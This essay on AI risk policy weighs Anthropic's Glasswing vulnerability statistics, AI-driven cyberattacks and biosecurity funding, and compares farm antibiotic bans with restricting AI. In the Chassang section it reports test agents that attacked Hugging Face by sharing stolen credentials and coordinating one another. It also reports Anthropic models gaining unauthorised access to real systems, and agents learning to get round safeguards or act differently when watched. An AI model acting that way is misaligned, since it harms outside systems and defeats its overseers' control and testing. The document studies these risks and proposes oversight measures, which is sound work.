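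The number of repairs has since grown, but by how much depends on which of Anthropic's own counts one uses.

| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Repaired, overall tally | Repaired, itemised ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 97 | – |
| Early September | 26,153 | 421 | 202 |
| November | 37,966 | 629 | 217 |

The September mismatch comes from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for the security company VulnCheck. The figure of 629 repairs, which EconoTimes reported on 30 November, seems to continue the larger series. It is out of 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, almost exactly the number of flaws that the ledger showed as reported to maintainers. The two counts therefore seem to differ only on repairs. The larger count puts the share repaired at 12%, up from 6% in May, and the smaller puts it at 4%.

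Even the larger count casts doubt on the idea of a head start. Confirmed repairs rose by 532 in the 27 weeks after 22 May, or about 20 a week. At that pace, the remaining 4,458 reports would take more than four years to clear. The real backlog is smaller, because many reports will prove mistaken or trivial, and some maintainers have probably repaired flaws without saying so. But it would have to be about an eighth as large for volunteers to clear it in the six or seven months before open-weight models catch up.

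### Are the reports any good?

Garrity's later analysis, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), is harsher. Between September and November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings, but its ledger recorded 15 more repairs. By November, 1,654 findings were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419. VulnCheck sells information about security flaws, so it competes with Anthropic for some of the same attention, but it took these numbers from Anthropic's published records.

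Maintainers also rated fewer flaws as serious than Claude did, 51.3% against 91.5% of those that both had rated. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), the maintainer of curl, which many other programs use to transfer data, received 45 reports. Of the 25 that VulnCheck lists as assessed, 19 were not security flaws and the other six were minor. Curl is unusually well tested, so the scans may well be more useful to other projects.

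VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and doubts that the flaws are as dangerous as the launch implied. That may be right, but attacks would also be rare if defenders had fixed the flaws first. The same problem came up with Denmark's growth promoters, because few people had fallen ill before the withdrawal. The duplicates waste maintainers' time, but they also show that other people are finding the same flaws, and some of those people may be attackers.

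The main shortage is of people who can tell a real flaw from a false alarm. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which Anthropic had been able to review about 6,000. The company now offers free scans to projects that ask for them, which leaves more of the checking to the maintainers. It has also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who wanted everything at once, and these probably account for much of the jump in reported flaws since September.

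Well-staffed projects can cope with large numbers of flaws. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the team behind the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the internet's servers, patched more than 1,000 flaws in one month. That is more than Glasswing's confirmed open-source total, though many of the Linux repairs may also have begun with a report from an AI.

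Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk of cyberattacks enough. It had already announced that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches installed.

### The attacks since September

Attackers have not needed the new flaws. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that attacks using AI had risen markedly since September. Criminals and others were running software built for authorised security testing on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. These tools work faster and search more thoroughly than a person, and they cost little to run. But the attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses, such as a forgotten password key or an unprotected entry point, and the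 NCSC said that good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

Both sides can use this evidence. It supports Kapoor and Narayanan, because attackers got around the AI companies' limits in predictable ways and ordinary defences still work against them. But the advice is old, and organisations that ignored it for years when attacks were rarer may not follow it now. The agency's evidence also leans towards clumsy attacks. It noted that current tools are noisy and easy to detect, so quieter attacks could be missing from its records.

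Money spent on finding new flaws does little against an attacker who logs in with an old password. Many organisations would get more from spending on a second login check, prompt updates and staff time to find and close old accounts. Glasswing is better suited to the next stage, when attackers can cheaply find new flaws. The NCSC published its next warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a week later, so it evidently expects attackers to move beyond the old methods.

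Defenders also have AI, but they can't use it as freely. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that attackers would gain more in the short run. An attacker's agent can try something, fail and try again. A defender's agent that shuts down the wrong machine may stop a factory or a hospital ward, so its owner will want a person to approve the decision. This is a serious objection to the hope that AI will follow the same course as fuzzers. Defenders could run a fuzzer on a copy of their software, where a crash did no harm, but they have to defend the live system.

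### Defences against engineered diseases

AI may make it easier to learn how to cause a disease outbreak, but Kapoor and Narayanan point out that knowledge is only part of what an attacker needs. They propose defences at the later stages of an attack, including better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and trusted experts who look for gaps in the safeguards. All of these would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

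Screening means that companies that make DNA to order check what a customer has asked for and who the customer is. This is easier to supervise than a rule for every laboratory, because there are far fewer suppliers than buyers. But a 2024 White House framework, which tied federal research grants to buying from suppliers that screen, left out buyers without federal money, and a year later the next administration ordered officials to revise or replace it. If nine in ten suppliers screen their orders, the system will stop fewer than nine in ten dangerous orders, because a determined buyer will look for a supplier that doesn't screen. Screening therefore needs to cover nearly all suppliers, including those in other countries.

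Kapoor and Narayanan count screening DNA orders as resilience, but it works as a restriction at source because it stops a use before any harm happens and relies on a chokepoint, in this case the DNA supplier instead of the AI company. DNA, like enriched uranium, is a physical product that someone has to make and ship, so it is easier to control than a file that anyone can copy.

Early detection limits the damage from an outbreak. As an invented example, if cases double every four days and a monitoring system raises the alarm 12 days sooner, the outbreak will be an eighth of the size when doctors start to respond. Monitoring costs the same every year whether or not there is an outbreak, which makes it easy to cut. A system that covers only a few rich cities will detect outbreaks elsewhere late. Early detection also achieves little without the staff and supplies to respond.

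Protective equipment and indoor air cleaning don't depend on knowing which disease is coming. A good mask works against a natural virus as well as an engineered one, whereas a vaccine has to match its target and takes time to develop. But the cost grows with the number of people protected. If a reusable mask cost $30 (another invented figure), a country buying one for each of 5 million essential workers would spend $150 million before paying for storage or replacements. That is more than the $130 million stated minimum for the OpenAI Foundation's whole programme, which also has to cover cyberattacks and medical treatments.

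### How much money is there?

The main sums that the two leading American developers and the foundation tied to one of them have announced come to about $250 million.

| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | more than $130 million | Defences against cyberattacks and engineered pandemics |
| Anthropic | up to $100 million | Credits for using its models in Project Glasswing |
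| Anthropic | $15 million | Cyber defence for American state and local governments |
| Anthropic | $4 million | Donations to open-source security |

The Glasswing figures come from PYMNTS, a financial news site, and the $15 million from StateScoop, which covers state government technology. The total overstates the spending in one way, because credits for a company's own product cost it less than their face value. But it also leaves out the far larger sums that governments, banks and technology companies spend on ordinary security every year, as well as a separate OpenAI programme of cybersecurity grants. Kapoor and Narayanan mention that programme and call such efforts important but insufficient.

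Companies spend far more on developing AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's suggested threshold for regulation is $1 billion in research spending a year, four times the $250 million, which has to last for more than a year. The $250 million is also about a sixth of the cost of bringing one new antibiotic to market.

How the money is split also matters. Anthropic set aside up to 25 times as much for the use of its models as for donations to open-source security. If the $4 million in donations were shared equally among the 680 projects with reported flaws, each would get less than $6,000, which might pay an experienced programmer for a few weeks. The credits can also help people write patches, so the split is less lopsided than it looks. But credits don't give maintainers more time, which is what the open-source projects have run out of.

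StateScoop reports that American state and local governments are struggling to fill gaps left by federal cybersecurity programmes that the Trump administration cancelled. A company's $15 million, divided among 50 states and thousands of local governments, will not fill those gaps. Kapoor and Narayanan found no concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as legal protection for independent safety researchers.

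They argue that resilience would still be far less burdensome than enforcing nonproliferation, but they don't estimate either burden. The comparison depends on the limit in question. Resilience is surely less burdensome than policing every open-weight model in the world, but it may not be less burdensome than delaying one model by 90 days.

### What money does not fix quickly

Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the places most at risk. More money would help all of them, but slowly. A hospital may depend on a scanner whose maker no longer updates its software, and the only complete fix is to replace the scanner. A water company can't switch off its pumps to install every patch. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*, quotes a description of such systems as "hard to defend in many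 ways that AI cannot fix". Anthropic now sends engineers to work on site with the people who run them. This seems the right idea, but a company has a limited number of engineers to send.

The NCSC's head blamed weaknesses that people had "tolerated for far too long", and the agency has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates that everyone will have to install at about the same time. However good the patches are, an office with one part-time technician will be among the last to install them, and training more technicians takes years.

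For some harms, there is no good defence to fund. Once a sexualised image of a real person has spread, websites can delete the copies they find, but people will already have seen it. Defences against misuse are also designed to stop human attackers. If an AI system deceived its own developers, repaired software and secure networks would limit what it could do, but no one yet has a reliable way to detect the deception. Nobody can stockpile supplies for a danger that no one has thought of, though spare hospital beds and good backups would help with many such dangers.

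## How far does the farm evidence apply to AI?

The farm evidence is a good guide to how people respond when a government restricts a useful product, but not to how dangerous AI is. With both farm antibiotics and AI, users gain while other people bear much of the harm. The two differ most in how fast they change and in what happens when people stop using them. Resistance on Danish farms fell within a few years, but nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded.

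In the blog post *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, David Manheim argues that biological risks differ from AI in more ways than they resemble it. Germs attack bodies, which change little and which scientists understand better every year, whereas AI could do harm through computers, courts, governments or the economy. A commenter replied that a difference matters only if it undermines the particular point someone is making. That seems right, so it is more useful to compare farm antibiotics and AI one feature at a time than to ask whether they are alike overall.

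### Chassang's antibiotic analogy

Chassang has developed the analogy furthest. *Interactive Alignment* starts from a simulated economy in which 100 AI agents grow hops or barley, trade to make beer, and decide how much of it to send to humans. Agents that keep more beer can expand their farms faster, so selfish rules spread through the population much as resistant bacteria take over a gut. Rules of simple generosity soon disappeared. The most successful agents refused to trade with selfish ones, but relaxed this rule when selfish agents were common. They sent about 25% more beer to humans than the next best group, though sharing still declined over time. Because Chassang designed the economy so that sharing would slow an agent's growth, the simulation shows that selection can work on AI agents, but not how often it does.

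The practical lessons come from hospitals and laboratories. One is that antibiotic doses too low to stop ordinary bacteria still favour resistant ones. Similarly, an AI agent that keeps meeting weak safeguards can learn to get round them and pass the method on in files, prompts or code, as bacteria pass on resistance genes in plasmids.

Chassang's evidence is a recent attack on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, by agents that were supposed to be taking a test. The agents shared discoveries and stolen credentials on a message board they had set up. About ten hours later, a new agent found the board, accepted an earlier agent's mistaken idea of how the test worked, and began directing hundreds of others. Some agents refused to join in, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". Ideas spread between the agents, but the agents did not copy themselves.

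But testing alone doesn't change a model. The trick lasts only if agents can leave notes for one another or the developer later trains a model on the records. Laboratories can control both, and Chassang recommends finding whatever a misbehaving agent has written and blocking other agents from reading it.

Laboratories can also harm outsiders directly. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet. Several Anthropic models, including Mythos 5, then gained unauthorised access to real systems.

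Chassang also argues that stress tests need oversight. Microbiologists sometimes deliberately expose bacteria to an antibiotic to learn how resistance might develop, and safety committees check how the bacteria are contained. Chassang suggests that AI laboratories register the riskiest experiments with an independent body, keep logs and report incidents. The rules would depend on the abilities an experiment might produce as well as the model it starts with.

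This is sensible, but the American policy of July 2026 that Chassang cites works by stopping federal funding for dangerous experiments that make germs more harmful. Private companies pay for most frontier AI research, so a similar condition on federal grants would hardly affect them.

Chassang's last lesson is to keep a reserve. WHO wants doctors to save some antibiotics for infections that nothing else cures. AI companies could likewise hold back some capability, so that the models they use to monitor or intervene against other agents are stronger than any agent in wide use and unfamiliar to those agents.

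An antibiotic held in reserve keeps most of its value as long as farmers don't feed chickens a closely related drug, but a reserved AI model loses its lead as other developers catch up, even if nobody outside the company ever uses it. Because open-weight models are only months behind, a company would have to keep building new models to hold in reserve, which would mean doing more of the research that some people want to slow.

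Chassang acknowledges that the comparison is limited because AI agents can plan ahead and bacteria can't. Insurgents may be a better comparison, because they survive by hiding among a larger population and lose when their neighbours inform on them. Chassang therefore wants developers to train ordinary agents to recognise bad behaviour in others, keep the evidence and report it clearly.

Planning also makes measurement harder, because an AI agent might behave differently when it is being tested. Bacteria don't, so Danish slaughterhouses could estimate resistance by testing one random colony per animal. But the people in the farm case did plan ahead. When the United States banned antibiotics for growth but not for prevention, critics called the remaining use "growth promotion by another name", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *It Just Got Harder to Give Antibiotics to Farm Animals*.

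### A small private gain and a shared cost

This feature holds for routine uses of AI and only half holds for the most valuable ones. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, lists five conditions under which sensible individual choices leave everyone worse off:

- Several people or companies decide independently.
- Each one's choice harms the others.
- Each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do.
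- All of them would be better off if they all stopped.
- Agreements are hard to enforce.

Before the bans, a farmer who gave up growth promoters alone would have borne the full cost. Dasdan argues that AI companies are in the same position if the payoffs are as he assumes. He also ranks AI as a harder problem than climate change or nuclear weapons, but this ranking is an opinion because it rests on his own scores.

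The five conditions require only that the private gain be larger than the user's own share of the harm, not that it be small. Overuse happens because the harm is shared, but the farm bans cost farmers little because the gain was small. Using an agent with unrestricted internet access to compare hotel prices combines a shared harm with a small gain. Using AI to build a company's next model also creates a shared harm, but the company would lose a great deal by stopping. Danish farmers' losses are therefore almost no guide to what that company would lose, or how hard it would fight a rule.

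### Harm that grows with total use

Every dose of an antibiotic adds to selection pressure for resistance, so Dutch officials could reduce the risk by setting a target for total use. A similar target for chatbots would achieve little, because most conversations add no risk and a single dangerous one could do more harm than a million others. Total use probably does matter for agents on the open internet, which attract more traps as they multiply, and for Chassang's agents if they can share what they learn.

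Use can also benefit third parties. The Cato Institute's *How Should Antibiotics Be Regulated?* points out that curing one patient stops the infection from spreading to others. Feeding penicillin to healthy pigs brings little such benefit. But when someone uses AI to find and repair a flaw in widely used software, everyone who installs the repair is safer, and a limit on total AI use would remove some of that protection too.

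### Use that wears out the defence

On farms, antibiotics were both the product people overused and the defence against infection. With AI, the product and the defence are usually separate, and only some defences wear out. Software repairs keep working, but training a model to refuse dangerous requests becomes less effective as people find ways round it and tell others.

Developers can repair their safeguards much faster than drug companies can replace an antibiotic. A company that runs its own model can change the safeguards for every customer at once, but it can't do this once it has released the model's weights. So the analogy with a drug that loses its effect fits open-weight models best and other models only loosely.

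### Harm that fades when use stops

The comparison between farm antibiotics and AI fails most clearly on reversal. Stewart recounts that in 1948 the bacteriologist Amalia Voureka found that penicillin-resistant bacteria could become sensitive again after contact with sensitive strains. She concluded that people should reconsider the forecast that all staphylococci would soon be resistant. But reversal helps only if people cut back, and doctors kept prescribing, so resistance kept spreading.

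Farm bans could not eliminate resistance, because some resistance genes are very old. The Cato Institute notes that scientists have found resistance even to synthetic drugs in cave bacteria cut off from the surface for four million years. But resistant bacteria became rarer in Denmark after its bans, because resistance usually puts bacteria at a disadvantage when the drug is absent.

Resistance can be a burden to bacteria, but a criminal who knows how to get round an AI safeguard is no worse off for remembering it, and a downloaded model works as well in five years as it does today. The knowledge loses its value when a developer changes the safeguard, and a pause in use does not make that happen sooner. Traps for browsing agents are an exception, since attackers would have less reason to maintain them if fewer agents visited them.

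Timing matters more when restricting open-weight AI models than when restricting farm antibiotics. Britain restricted penicillin in pig feed 18 years after allowing it and could still hope to regain some of the drug's effectiveness. A government that waited that long to restrict a dangerous open-weight model could not regain any control over it, however strict the rule.

### A product that can be counted and prescribed

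Denmark could calculate each farm's antibiotic use because antibiotics are physical products that pharmacies sell. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, found that controlling things like software and knowledge had been far harder than controlling materials and equipment.

Only some AI use can be tracked. A company that runs its own model can record every request, which is more complete than Denmark's record of farm antibiotic use. But AI has no equivalent of the daily dose. A vet knows roughly how much tylosin a 50-kilogram pig needs, whereas nobody knows how much AI-generated text is dangerous. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer has no record of how they use it.

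Computer chips are the obvious physical product to control, and many researchers have compared them with uranium. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. Some of them warn that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that uranium has no equivalent of a trained model that anyone can copy. Controls on chips would also miss models that need little computing power. For these, *Small models, big threats* (2026) suggests testing models for dangerous abilities and guarding what a misuser would need next. For example, someone who gets a virus design from a model still needs a laboratory to make it.

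### The speed of change

Antibiotic resistance built up over decades, so officials still had time to respond even though monitoring was slow. According to Stewart, there seem to be no studies of how common resistant strains were outside hospitals until 1957, 12 years after Fleming's Nobel lecture. A 12-year delay in AI would span dozens of model releases, and METR measured a large jump in speed between two models only four months apart.

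Kapoor and Narayanan would object that abilities and adoption are different things. Their earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, stresses that people have usually taken up new technologies slowly. This is a fair point about harms that depend on millions of users, such as traps for browsing agents, and slow adoption gives governments more time to deal with them. It is less reassuring about misuse by a few skilled people, since attacks with AI tools rose markedly within a few months in autumn 2026.

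Vermeer describes a related problem, the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't see what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is hard to change. Denmark partly escaped this, because resistance still fell when it restricted antibiotics after 40 years of use. With AI, governments would have to act on weaker evidence or accept some permanent harm.

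### Two uses in the cost model

The rule that restriction pays when (1 − *s*) × *d* > *v* + *c* can also test particular uses of AI.

| | Sexualised images of real people without consent | Searching software for security flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use (*d*) | Large, never measured | None for most uses, very large for a few; average unknown |
| User's loss (*v*) | Close to nothing | Large for people defending their own systems |
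| Enforcement (*c*) | Probably low for apps on open sale | Low for closed models, very high for downloaded ones |
| Share that comes back (*s*) | Unknown | Low at first, then rising; never measured |

Restriction looks strong for nudified images. The EU's ban on nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Providers must build in safeguards such as safe prompt design or abuse detection (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). Nobody yet knows how many users will switch to tools outside the law.

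The ban can be worthwhile even if many users switch to other tools. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *v* and *c* are one euro each per image. If switching brings back half the harm, the ban is worthwhile when an image does more than 4 euros of harm. The threshold rises to 20 euros if 90% of the harm comes back, and to 200 euros at 99%. Most people would put the harm to the person shown well above 200 euros. The ban would increase total harm if, for example, 60% of users moved to tools that were twice as harmful.

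The case for restricting AI tools that search software for flaws looks weak because, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns, the same tools can help both attackers and defenders. In July 2025, for example, a Google AI tool found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about. The tool found it early enough for it to be repaired before anyone exploited it, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

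Suppose that attackers make 5 of every 100 requests and each does 100 units of harm, while each of the other 95 requests is worth 10 units to a defender. The average harm is 5 units per request and the average loss from a ban is 9.5, so a ban does more harm than good even if no attacker finds a substitute. If attackers made 10 of every 100 requests and enforcement used up 0.5 units per request, a ban would do more good than harm only if attackers could still do less than 5% of the original harm by other means.

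Identity checks do better on the first set of numbers. If they cost defenders 0.5 per request and cost 0.5 to run, they are worthwhile as long as less than 80% of the harm still occurs, whether because attackers get past the checks or switch models. The answer depends on the real share of requests that come from attackers, which nobody has published.

The share that comes back also depends on the attacker. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI found all nine test flaws with specially built software and none without it. Limits on frontier models may therefore stop amateurs who can't build such software, but they do much less against criminal organisations and state-backed groups, which can. According to the same paper, limits do buy some time, but the government reversed its June export controls in under three weeks.

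Denmark at least had decent estimates of *v* and *s*. For these two uses of AI, all four values are guesses.

### Did the comparison pick a favourable case?

A critic could say that growth promoters were bound to make restriction look good, because they were worth little, vets and pharmacies could control them, and resistance declined after farmers stopped using them. A different case would give a different lesson, most obviously the American export controls on encryption, which Kapoor and Narayanan cite.

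Vermeer judges that the controls on strong encryption probably limited its spread around the world, but the people who most worried the security agencies could still get it. American software companies lost customers to foreign rivals. The restrictions also slowed the use of encryption at home and led engineers to deliberately build weak options into common standards, which left security holes for years. Like AI and unlike antibiotics, encryption is software that spreads by copying and that businesses everywhere need.

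Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concluded that different kinds of AI need different models. Nuclear-style controls may suit dangerous AI that needs scarce equipment, and the looser approach taken to the internet may suit AI that poses little risk. For AI that is both dangerous and easy to get, Vermeer suggests looking at genetic engineering and warns against copying the encryption controls. Vermeer did not include farm antibiotics in the comparison, and they would fit few of the AI systems that worry people most.

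The objection is largely right that one case, however well documented, can't settle whether restriction works in general. Hatz makes a similar point about nuclear history, which happened only once and can't be compared with an alternative version. The farm record is a little better because many countries restricted antibiotics in different ways. Some rules, such as Britain's partial ban, achieved little, and those failures are as useful for AI as the Danish success.

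Hatz also found that a comparison can be useful even when the cases are not closely alike, for instance by warning people what not to try. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly draws on how tobacco and oil companies misrepresented evidence, while stating that it does not assume AI companies have the same motives.

The farm evidence can show how producers behave under a restriction. They tend to forecast larger losses than they suffer. American farm groups warned that a ban would mean more animal deaths, higher costs and higher prices, according to Alberta Farmer Express' *Antibiotic Ban On Livestock May Hurt U.S. Food Safety*. Some of this happened in Denmark, but pig farmers' costs rose by only about 1%. Producers also tend to turn to the nearest legal substitute, and they comply more reliably when a rule bans a product outright than when it bans only certain uses.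 These habits come from ordinary commercial incentives, which AI companies and their customers share.

The farm evidence can't show how large the risks of AI are. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe within a few years and someone who thinks the danger is mostly hype could agree on every Danish figure, but they would still disagree about *d*, and so about whether to restrict frontier models at all.
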